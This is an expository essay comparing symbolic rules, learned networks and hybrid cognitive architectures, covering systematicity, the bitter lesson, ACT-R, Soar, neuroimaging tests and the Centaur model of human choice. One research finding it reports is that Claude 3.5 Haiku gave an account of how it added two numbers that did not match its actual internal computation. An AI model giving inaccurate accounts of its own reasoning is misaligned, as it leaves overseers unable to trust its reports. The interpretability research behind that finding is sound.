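*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, contains the best-known theoretical argument for symbols. It argues against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that nobody can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. If thoughts consist of reusable parts in a structure, anyone who has the parts and the structure can form both thoughts. If a network's states have no such parts, the network could just as easily have one ability without the other, and systematicity would be an accident. They conclude that the mind works on structured symbols, regardless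 of how its neurons work.

They contrast a speaker with a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The tourist may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The difference grows quickly with vocabulary. With 100 names and 50 verbs, the pattern "name, verb, name" yields 500,000 sentences. A phrase book needs an entry for each, but a speaker needs only the 150 words and the pattern.

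They argue that inference shows the same regularity. Anyone who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network with a separate unit for each sentence could make the first two inferences but not the third.

A mail robot that can carry a parcel from Lee to Kim should be able to carry one from Kim to Lee without further training. A rule with variables for sender and recipient makes this possible, because it applies to any pair of people. An if-then rule that names specific cases doesn't generalize this way. Soar's maze rule about square C5 and destination A1, for example, doesn't help on a trip from A1 to C5, so a programmer who wrote only rules of that sort would need a separate one for each combination of square and destination.

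Connectionists objected that their networks could have structure too. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, point to many attempts to represent structure in networks, and conclude that structured representation cannot be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that a network can implement a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits do, but argued that the symbolic system then explains the systematicity. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a "language of thought", an inner code with sentence-like structure, is not an alternative to that code.

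The dilemma troubles psychologists more than engineers. If a trained network treats Lee and Kim interchangeably, the parcel arrives, whatever the mechanism is called. People are also less systematic than the argument requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn predict that inferences of the same logical type draw on similar abilities. But in the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, most people fail to correctly check an abstract rule about letters and numbers, while many succeed with a rule of the same form about under-age drinking. It is sensible to expect systematicity from any capable agent, but the argument does not show that a programmer has to supply the structure.

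### Marcus on generalisation

Gary Marcus turned the point about structure into a claim about what networks can learn. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he considers a simple network trained to copy even numbers written in binary, such as 0110. Every example ends in 0. When the network later receives 0111, it tends to output 0110. Standard training changes a connection in proportion to the activity arriving through it, so the connections from the last input, which was always 0, never changed. Meanwhile, the network learned to keep the last output at 0. A program containing the line "output = input" would copy 0111 correctly, because its variable stands for any number.

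Marcus bases the general case for hybrids, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), on the premise that neural networks learn well but generalise weakly, while symbolic systems generalise well but learn weakly. His earlier paper, *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), calls for a hybrid architecture that combines large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, with reasoning and cognitive models, meaning internal models of the situation at hand. By 2026 he was describing systems in which networks recognise patterns and classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need" and consider hybrids the most promising path where structured knowledge and trustworthiness matter. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked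 its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American.

The copying example shows only that one kind of network fails after one kind of training. A network that uses the same connections for every digit would copy odd numbers correctly, and one trained on many varied tasks might learn copying as a general operation. Marcus's conclusion follows only if networks will always generalise weakly, which is a prediction about systems that nobody had built when he first made it.

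Marcus has some surprising support from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and the best-known critic of hand-built knowledge. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the growing range of problems that language models can solve. Sutton replied that gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new ones. He said that networks generalise well only when researchers have kept adjusting them until they do. Marcus and Sutton agree about this weakness, but Marcus would address it with symbols and Sutton with better learning algorithms.

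### How much a correct rule saves

Prior knowledge reduces what an agent has to learn. Suppose a mail robot works in a building with 50 junctions, 50 possible destinations, four directions at each junction and traffic that varies by the hour. A table with a learned value for every combination has 50 × 50 × 4 × 24, or 240,000, entries. If one direction at each of five junctions leads to a stairwell, a single rule against entering stairwells covers 5 × 50 × 24, or 6,000, of them. That is only 2.5% of the table, but without the rule, the robot could learn those entries only by falling, and it could not apply what it learned at one junction to another.

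A map saves far more. If the robot has a map of how the building's 80 corridors connect, and a rule that the times along a route add up, it needs only a time for each corridor at each hour. That makes 1,920 numbers, 125 times fewer than the table holds, and a planner calculates the other values from them. Xavier, the robot at Carnegie Mellon, worked roughly this way.

A standard result in learning theory makes the point more general. Suppose a learner has N hypotheses to choose from, one of them is correct, and it picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples. Its error rate will then be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples m satisfies

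m ≥ [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / ε

Suppose a robot must learn which of 1,000 situations are safe. Each may be safe or unsafe, so the number of possible hypotheses, N, is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence, about 6,960 examples are enough. If correct rules settle 900 of the situations in advance, N falls to 2¹⁰⁰, and about 720 examples are enough. But the formula holds only if the correct hypothesis is still among the N. A single wrong rule removes it, and further examples cannot restore it.

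These counts also overstate the advantage of rules, because they compare rules with a table, which, unlike a neural network, doesn't apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Robotics researcher Jiayuan Mao offers a fairer comparison in Scientific American, using questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. If a network recognises the objects and a symbolic program reasons about their relations, 70,000 examples are enough, and 7,000 still give 92%. This reduction depends on the designers already knowing how to reason about "behind". It matters most where examples are expensive, as they are for a robot that breaks things while it learns.

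### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the most influential case against building in knowledge. Sutton observes that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents, and that this always helps at first. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from using more computation for search and learning instead. He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed.

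Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech and vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that needed much more computation, and the statistical models won. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn which features to detect and do much better, although he notes that they keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same connections at every position in an image. Even Sutton's examples therefore contain some structure that people designed, and the same kind of structure would let Marcus's network copy odd numbers.

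Sutton's conclusion does not follow from cheaper computation alone. Suppose rules let a hybrid match a purely learned agent while using an eighth of the computation. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the learned agent will reach the hybrid's present level in six years on the same budget, but by then the hybrid will also have eight times as much computation. The learned agent catches up only if the rules stop helping as learning improves, and it gets ahead only if they start to reduce the hybrid's performance.

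Sutton gives three reasons to expect this. Researchers who spend time on human knowledge have less time for scalable methods, they become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to use more computation. The first two reasons concern researchers and would apply to any approach a researcher favours. The third concerns the agent, and how strongly it applies depends on the rule. A ban on stairwells leaves the robot free to learn everything else. Rules that determine which features an agent can attach values to restrict learning much more. The Soar agent, for example, cannot learn a value for monsters because they appear in none of its numeric rules.

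The lesson is also compatible with symbolic machinery. Sutton counts both search and learning as methods that scale, and a search through possible actions needs some model of which actions are possible and what they lead to. Soar searches this way when it imagines moves in a substate. Sutton objects to hand-written content, such as a rule that prefers the east corridor. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

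Sutton's argument is an induction from a few cases over 70 years, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and he already had a view when he chose them. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems did the research, Sutton acknowledged that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history". Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, adds that no known law of nature requires AI to keep improving.

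### What Sutton has said since, and the case of language models

Sutton's comments since then vary more than his reputation suggests. In 2025 he told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle and "should be friends", although in practice they have been enemies. He had made the same concession near the beginning of the essay.

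Sutton calls his proposed design OaK, short for "options and knowledge", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The agent sets itself subproblems and, for each one, learns an option, which is a way of behaving that may take many steps. It also learns a model of what each option leads to, so that it can plan in units larger than a single step. He thinks the core could fit in about five pages of code, and he predicts that future textbooks will still recommend building in some good domain knowledge. He has no large-scale example, because networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to found his own lab.

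OaK, like Soar, is a cognitive architecture. Sutton and the makers of Soar disagree mainly about who should supply the knowledge in such an architecture. A Soar programmer writes the first rules and lets the agent refine them, whereas an OaK agent would have to find its own subproblems and concepts.

Language models complicate the argument, although many people treat them as its best confirmation. Sutton told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another defeat for the human-knowledge approach. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) argues that the analogy with games fails because a program can generate unlimited games of Go, but somebody has to write each text.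 Developers now choose training data to improve results on particular tests, which amounts to replacing hundreds of hand-written patterns with hundreds of examples of each pattern. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a similar comparison in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Developers have spent billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write out questions, answers and reasoning, much as companies once paid experts to help turn their knowledge into programs.

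These observations weaken the use of language models as evidence against human knowledge, but they don't support hand-written rules. Experts supplied their knowledge as examples, and training stored it in connection strengths that nobody can read as rules. The source of an agent's knowledge is a separate question from the form in which the agent stores it. Sutton's lesson is about the source, and he prefers experience to people, whereas the case for hybrids is largely about the form. For example, a Soar agent that plans a route and compiles the result has a readable rule that no person wrote, while a language model has an enormous amount of human knowledge in unreadable form.

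### Where the rules come from

Long before the bitter lesson, critics objected to the amount of work needed to build agents by hand, which researchers call the knowledge-acquisition problem. Know-how is vast and full of exceptions, and experts often cannot put it into words. Somebody has to extract it, write it down and revise it when the world changes. If that work grows faster than the benefit, hand-built agents will never cover more than narrow tasks.

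The most ambitious attempt to overcome it is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in a logical language. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American. Cyc can infer from "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile" that seeing your child would make you smile. But some people do not love their children, and seeing a loved one in hospital may not make anyone smile. Each exception needs another statement, which may have its own exceptions. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses symbols in her own work, calls the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea" and recommends symbols only where they help.

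The work of maintaining rules can grow faster than the number of rules. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, any of which might conflict, and a thousand rules form 499,500. Many of these pairs are harmless, since rules that never apply in the same situation cannot conflict. But a programmer still has more to check when adding a rule to a large set than to a small one, and after a building is renovated, someone has to find every rule that depends on the old floor plan.

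Nason and Laird acknowledged that using rules to connect features with values, as their own design does, "begs the question as to where those rules come from", and they planned to let agents create new rules by specialising existing ones. Chunking and CLARION's rule extraction partly solve this problem, since both produce rules without a programmer, but they build those rules from features that the programmer or the sensors already provide. Language models can now write rules too, which makes rules easier to produce, but somebody still has to check them.

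Learned agents also have an acquisition problem, since developers spend money on expert examples to train them. The fair comparison is between the cost of writing a rule and the cost of collecting enough examples to replace it. The rule is far cheaper for "never enter a stairwell", but examples are cheaper for recognising a cup from any angle, because nobody has managed to write a rule for that.

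### Symbols and the world

A robot can't apply a rule about stairwells unless it can recognize a stairwell. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Harnad argues that a purely symbolic program is in the same position because it manipulates symbols by their shape, and any meaning they have comes from the people who interpret them.

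This argument counts against purely symbolic agents, but Harnad's own solution is a hybrid. Neural networks would learn to connect basic names, such as "horse" and "stripes", to sensory input. Rules could then combine these names into new symbols, for instance by defining a zebra as a horse with stripes. An agent with both parts could recognise the first zebra it saw. The new symbol inherits the meaning of the old ones, along with any errors in how the network applies them. If the network mistakes a donkey painted with stripes for a horse, the agent will identify it as a zebra.

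The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) went further in *Intelligence without Representation*, arguing that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligence. He thought it better to "use the world as its own model", since the world is always up to date. In his view, when researchers give a program a symbolic description, such as the fact that a person can sit on a chair, they have already done the hard part, which is finding the chair in a cluttered room and deciding that sitting is what matters. Brooks built robots with no central description of the world. In one of them, a bottom layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, another layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places.

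Brooks's robots worked in real offices, which is good evidence that avoiding obstacles requires no symbolic model, but weaker evidence about tasks that depend on things out of sight. A robot that responds only to what it senses now cannot avoid the lobby at lunchtime until it gets there. To avoid it sooner, the robot needs a record of earlier trips and some idea of where the lobby is. Soar also partly answers the criticism, because it drops its proposals as soon as new input contradicts them.

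Brooks's engineers wired the layers of his robots by hand, although people sometimes group him with the advocates of learning. The robots had plenty of built-in structure and learned little or nothing, so the bitter lesson applies to them as much as to Cyc. Brooks objected to detailed internal models, whereas Sutton wants the agent to learn such a model for itself.

### Networks that develop symbol-like mechanisms

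The arguments for hybrids would be much weaker if networks could develop variables and rules on their own. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this with an invented language. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "wif" a green one, while "fep" after a word means its circle appears three times. Someone who has seen "wif fep" but never "dax fep" should still answer "dax fep" with three red circles. People gave the answer the rules required about 81% of the time.

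Lake and Baroni trained a standard type of network on a long series of small puzzles in which words such as "dax" changed meaning from one puzzle to the next. Memorising the meanings was useless, so the network could succeed only by working out each word's meaning from a few examples and then recombining the words. After this training, it performed about as well as people on new puzzles and made some of the same mistakes. This answers the claim that an ordinary network cannot be systematic. On other tests, however, it failed completely when the correct output was longer than any it had seen in training.

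Its systematicity also depended on researchers, who wrote the program that generated the puzzles from explicit grammars. The structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the mind must have was in the training puzzles instead. This fits Sutton's remark that when networks generalise well, researchers have arranged it.

Language models train mostly on ordinary text, so they are a better test of what emerges without such lessons. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave open models sequences of arbitrary items that followed a pattern such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and examined the models' attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers replaced each item with something like its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predicted which role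 should come next, and later heads retrieved the item that filled this role. Disabling these heads damaged performance, so they helped produce the correct answers. Roles that any item can fill are close to what Marcus means by variables.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

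Such findings refute the claim that networks must lack structure and seriously weaken the argument that designers have to build symbols by hand to get flexible behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the networks have learned to implement a symbolic system, and that may be right as a point about psychology. But the main issue for an engineer is whether someone has to write that system, and even on this account nobody did.

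The arguments for hybrids that concern control still hold. A programmer can read a Soar rule, change it and be sure that the new version is in force. Researchers needed special tools and a good deal of work to find the role-tracking heads, and finding them did not guarantee that the same heads would do the job on the next prompt. A learned mechanism can also differ from the rule a person would expect. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another worked out the last digit. When prompted for its method, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, which was plausible but did not match the pathways they had found.

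### What argument cannot settle

A rule is worth having if it saves enough training, or prevents enough failures, to outweigh the work of writing and maintaining it and the harm it does when it is wrong. A rule about the stairwell is clearly worth having, but a rule to avoid the lobby at noon may help for a year and then do harm when the food carts move.

The central disagreement about scale also depends on measurement. Suppose a hybrid's rules give the wrong answer in 2% of situations and always override what the agent has learned, so its error rate cannot fall below 2%. A purely learned agent starts at 32% after 1,000 trips, and its error rate halves with every tenfold increase in experience. It reaches 2% after ten million trips and then overtakes the hybrid. A fleet of a thousand robots, each making twenty trips a day, would need about 16 months to collect that much experience. If the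 error rate halves only with every hundredfold increase, the fleet would need nearly 14,000 years. Sutton's argument and the case for built-in knowledge are compatible with either rate, so the only way to know which applies is to measure it on the task.

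## Evidence from human behaviour and the brain

Psychologists began combining rules with learned values because neither alone could explain how people behave in experiments. In one common memory test, participants see letters one at a time and press one key if a letter matches the one two places earlier and another if it does not. They make mistakes when they lose track of the letters, but they know what the keys are for as soon as they read the instructions. An agent that learned only from reward would need many trials to learn what each key is for.

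Other choices change slowly. Someone who repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without being told which pays better shifts towards one of them as wins and losses build up. In the 1990s, Marsha Lovett and John Anderson found a similar shift in the stick puzzle. People moved towards the strategy that had been working more often, but the stick that looked closest in length to the goal still influenced them.

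*SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) recounts how ACT-R developed in response to this evidence. A 1976 ancestor consisted of production rules and a network of facts. In 1983 Anderson gave each fact an activation, because all-or-nothing recall could not match the graded way people remember. Utilities for choosing between rules came in 1993.

Fu and Anderson, in *From recurrent choice to skill learning* (2006), extended this idea with a single reinforcement-learning mechanism for both repeated choices and skills. The mechanism reproduces the effects of a reward's probability, size, variability and delay. It also reproduces the "goal gradient" in maze learning, in which the turns nearest the goal are the easiest to learn, and preference reversals, in which someone switches which of two options they prefer.

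People and animals often prefer a small, early reward to a larger, later one, but switch to the larger one when both are delayed by the same amount. These reversals help to test learning formulas because some formulas cannot produce them. Suppose a person can have 4 points after one second or 10 points after six. ACT-R's current formula subtracts a point per second, which leaves 3 and 4, so the larger reward has the higher value. Adding ten seconds to both delays changes the values to −7 and −6, and the larger reward is still ahead by the same margin. A formula that divides the reward by one plus the delay gives 2 and 1.4 at first, which favours the small reward, but 0.33 and 0.59 after the extra ten seconds, which favours the large one.

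Behaviour does not always show which kind of learned number people use, though. Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin (2007), in *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice*, discuss evidence that long practice with immediate feedback does not always lead people to the best-paying option. For example, people choose more nearly at random when the better option's payoffs vary a lot. One earlier model explained this as reinforcement learning among strategies, with a learned utility for each strategy. Lebiere and colleagues instead used ACT-R's memory for individual past outcomes, which also relies on numbers that come from experience but does not need a utility for each strategy.

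### Planning and habit

Researchers often use the two-step task to separate learned habits from planning. Participants choose one of two spaceships. The first flies to the red planet 70% of the time and the blue planet 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Participants then choose an alien on the planet they reach, who may give them treasure. The chance of treasure drifts over time, so participants have to keep learning.

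Suppose someone takes the first ship, which reaches the blue planet only 30% of the time, lands there and finds treasure. A learner that only records which choices led to reward will favour the first ship. A planner will favour the second, because it reaches the blue planet 70% of the time. If the planner now values the blue planet at 0.6 and the red one at 0.4, the first ship is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46, and the second is worth 0.54.

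Early studies found signs of both patterns in people's choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which overloading people's working memory made them plan less and rely more on habit, as expected if people combine deliberate reasoning with learned values.

But the mixture may partly reflect confusion about the task. In a 2020 study, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people more detailed instructions, including a version about magic carpets, and the participants mostly planned. The researchers also showed that a pure planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. Their result weakens the evidence for two processes in this task, but it also shows how much a few sentences of instruction can change behaviour.

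### Dopamine and the basal ganglia

Evidence from the brain supports learned values more strongly than rules. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect fruit juice after a signal. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

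This pattern closely matches the reward prediction error, which has the same form as the error that Soar learns from:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the animal expected, V(s′) is the value of what comes next, and r and γ are again the reward and the discount. If the juice is worth 1 and the animal expects nothing, δ is 1 when the juice arrives. Once the animal fully expects the juice, δ is 0 if it comes and −1 if it does not. δ is now about 1 when the signal appears, because the signal comes without warning and raises the expected value.

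Dopamine strongly affects the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Jilk and colleagues write that these structures receive input from many areas of the cortex and send output mainly to the frontal cortex, which keeps information active for the current task. ACT-R's rules and buffers form a similar loop. Anderson's group therefore matches the choice of a rule to the basal ganglia and the buffers largely to the prefrontal cortex.

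Anderson and Lebiere (2008), in *Developing a Complete and Effective ACT-R Architecture*, call the match approximate, especially for memory of facts, which involves the hippocampus, much of the cortex and the prefrontal areas that control recall. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* notes that models differ on whether the basal ganglia act directly on the prefrontal cortex or modulate it through other regions.

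Even a precise match would not show that the brain contains production rules. A neural network with no explicit rules can also learn from prediction errors and select one action at a time. The dopamine findings support learned values in both hybrids and purely learned agents, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

### The connectome test

The Common Model of Cognition, the shared outline based on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, can be tested against brain data. If its five parts correspond to brain regions, activity should spread between those regions along the connections it proposes. In 2021 the psychologist Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested this prediction on scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain data from healthy young adults. The participants performed tasks involving working memory, language, social inference and other abilities. The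 Common Model fitted the data better than six rival layouts.

Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, repeated the comparison with 168 people who were lying in the scanner with no task. Each person provided 28 minutes of data over two days. The method, dynamic causal modelling, describes activity in the five regions as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

where y is the activity, A contains the strengths of the connections between regions, and C gives the effect of outside influences x. Each layout specifies which connections in A may exist. Three of the rivals connected every region to a single hub, and three arranged the regions in a hierarchy from perception to action. Because a resting person has no task events to put in x, the team used slow waves at four frequencies and let every wave affect every region. This made the test harder for the Common Model, since the waves could have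 explained the activity without any connections.

The Common Model again fitted best, after a penalty for the number of parameters, with odds of more than 10²⁵⁰ to one against each rival. Odds multiply across participants, so 168 people whose scans each favoured it by about 31 to one would produce a figure of this size. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same layout. When the team allowed different layouts to suit different people, the Common Model had a 96.4% probability of being the best fit for more people than any rival. Connection strengths at rest had an average correlation of 0.83 with those during tasks, almost as high as the 0.84 between one task and another.

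This is good evidence that the Common Model's connections describe large-scale brain activity better than those six alternatives. The alternatives are simplified layouts, not working versions of other cognitive architectures, so the comparison doesn't test the Common Model against those architectures. One of the alternatives is also quite close to the Common Model, which Sibert and colleagues describe as roughly a hub around working memory with an extra link between perception and action.

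Dynamic causal modelling can only rank the layouts that researchers give it. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, partly addressed this by inferring a network from the task data without a proposed layout. The result shared many connections with the Common Model. Neither method shows what happens inside a region. If a neural network with no rules replaced procedural memory and kept the same connections, the model would pass the same test.

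### SAL: joining rules to simulated neurons

Leabra, developed by Randall O'Reilly's group, is built from simplified simulated neurons instead of rules. The neurons compete with one another and learn from associations, errors and, in some parts of the model, reward. When the ACT-R and Leabra teams began working together in 2006, they found that their designs had similar overall structures. In both, the basal ganglia select actions, a separate system stores facts, and reward changes which actions the agent is likely to choose.

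Anderson and Lebiere treat this agreement as strong support, because one team started from behaviour and the other from neurons. But the two efforts were not fully independent. Lebiere and Anderson had tried to build ACT-R out of neural networks in 1993, and they later removed features from ACT-R that seemed too hard for neurons to implement. The architectures also differ in that Leabra needs separate memory systems for learning new facts quickly and learning general patterns slowly, while ACT-R uses a single memory for both.

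The teams called their combination SAL, for Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra. Its first version controlled a character in the video game Unreal Tournament. After an operator typed "find armor", ACT-R's rules moved the character from room to room and directed its attention to objects. A Leabra network, trained on views from many angles and distances, identified each object from its image. When the character found the armour, it picked it up.

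Neither architecture could do the task alone at that time. ACT-R could not recognise objects in raw images, and Leabra had not been shown to control a search lasting several minutes. The developers made the task easier by giving the agent the map positions as symbols, and they themselves linked the network's outputs to ACT-R's symbols. Jilk and colleagues acknowledge that neither theory explains how symbols arise. Two of these four researchers, Jilk and O'Reilly, held senior positions at a company that stood to benefit financially from SAL projects.

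A closer combination of the two modelled the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Unlike earlier symbolic and neural models, it reproduced the finding that people miss fewer second targets when they exert less control. This was a harder test of SAL as a theory of people than finding armour, because the model had to reproduce a particular human failure.

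### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people would do in psychology experiments, without trying to design the parts of a mind. They converted 160 experiments into text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and every key they pressed. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they added adjustable connections equal to 0.15% of the original model and trained only those.

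The team held back 10% of participants for testing and scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised cognitive models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% respectively for the person's choice. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Without training on human choices, Llama came close to models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

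Centaur also predicted behaviour well when the experiments changed (lower scores are better). Its training data included the two-step task with spaceships but not with magic carpets. On the carpet version it scored 0.51, against 0.61 for a model that combined planning and habit. The training data also included tasks related to a three-option task, but only with other numbers of options. On the three-option task Centaur scored 0.42, against 0.98 for the cognitive model.

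Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models may come partly from how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. They fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for everyone, so a cautious person and a reckless one had the same learning rate. Centaur reads all of a participant's earlier choices and can adjust its predictions to that person. This adjustment is a real ability, but psychologists would normally let a cognitive model's parameters differ between people too.

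Critics have questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the cognitive models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) made larger changes to the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices remained.

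A sequence of key presses contains useful patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and Centaur evidently uses them. But Liu and Ding also found that it did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it does not ignore the task. The instruction to press J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict people, and the people in these transcripts pressed other keys. A good predictor would therefore disregard an instruction that the participant was not following.

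Another objection is that prediction does not reveal mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues listed features that standard theories attribute to people in the two-step task, including values that change after each reward, explicit planning and a limited working memory. Centaur had only one of them, the ability to keep information available between steps. Its connections do not change during the task, and its memory has nothing like the human limit of three or four items. Da Pelo and colleagues also report that five other language models, given a description of the task's rewards but not trained on human choices, fitted the task about as well. That comparison is rough because they estimated the other models' probabilities from repeated answers but took Centaur's directly from the model.

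Even if Centaur predicts single choices well, it may not be a good substitute for a human participant over a whole session, where its earlier choices affect later ones. Binz and colleagues tested this in three experiments and found human-like results, including a mix of planners and habit learners in the two-step task. Musslick (2025) nevertheless titled an assessment of Centaur as a simulated participant *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, after the system that predicts protein structures. *Centaur: A model without a theory* values the collection of experiments but disputes that Centaur contributes much to a theory of cognition.

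Centaur's makers addressed some doubts in the original paper. They found no sign that Llama had memorised the experiments, and versions of Llama trained for other purposes predicted people's behaviour no better than the original Llama. Live Science asked them about a later critique, but they had not responded when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

### How much a good fit proves

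One of the most useful results in the Centaur paper is about a much simpler model. In an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of people's strategy. In that description, people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

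The team turned the proposed rule into a mathematical model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had often followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings.

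So the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two readable strategies. One counts the positive ratings equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, while the second, third and fourth like product B. Equal counting favours B by 3 to 2, and the weighted strategy favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. If the weighted strategy has a share σ of the total, A comes out ahead when 0.25σ is greater than 1 − σ, that is, when σ is above 0.8. With σ fitted separately for each person, the model scored 71.7 on this task, about the same as Centaur, a network with 70 billion connections.

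The same example shows why a good fit should be interpreted with caution. The AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood of the data, so each extra parameter must multiply the likelihood by more than about 2.7 to lower the AIC. The AIC includes a penalty for σ but not for the researchers' decision to average the strategies, which they made after examining ten of the choices that the earlier model had predicted worst. A fair test of the final model would use new participants.

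Models in ACT-R have the same weakness. In the stick-puzzle model, a psychologist can adjust the four rules' starting utilities, the noise, the learning rate, the reward for success and the margin at which one stick counts as clearly closer. With eight adjustable numbers, the model could quite easily fit a short table of results. The psychologist also wrote the four rules knowing which strategies people use, and no standard penalty accounts for that knowledge. Keeping the same learning rate across many tasks reduces this freedom, and requiring the model to predict the choices of people whose data weren't used to build it reduces it further.

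### From people to machines

Models of people often combine rules with learned values because people follow a new instruction at once but change their habits slowly, and a model has to reproduce both. Production rules with utilities do this, although the Centaur model predicts much of the same behaviour without them.

Evidence from people does not establish that combining symbolic rules with learned values makes an artificial agent more reliable, because people work under limits that machines do not share. People can keep only a few items in mind, so they have good reason to rely on habit instead of planning every move. A mail robot can store every trip it has made and recalculate its route at each junction, so it may gain much less from learned habits, or gain from them for different reasons.

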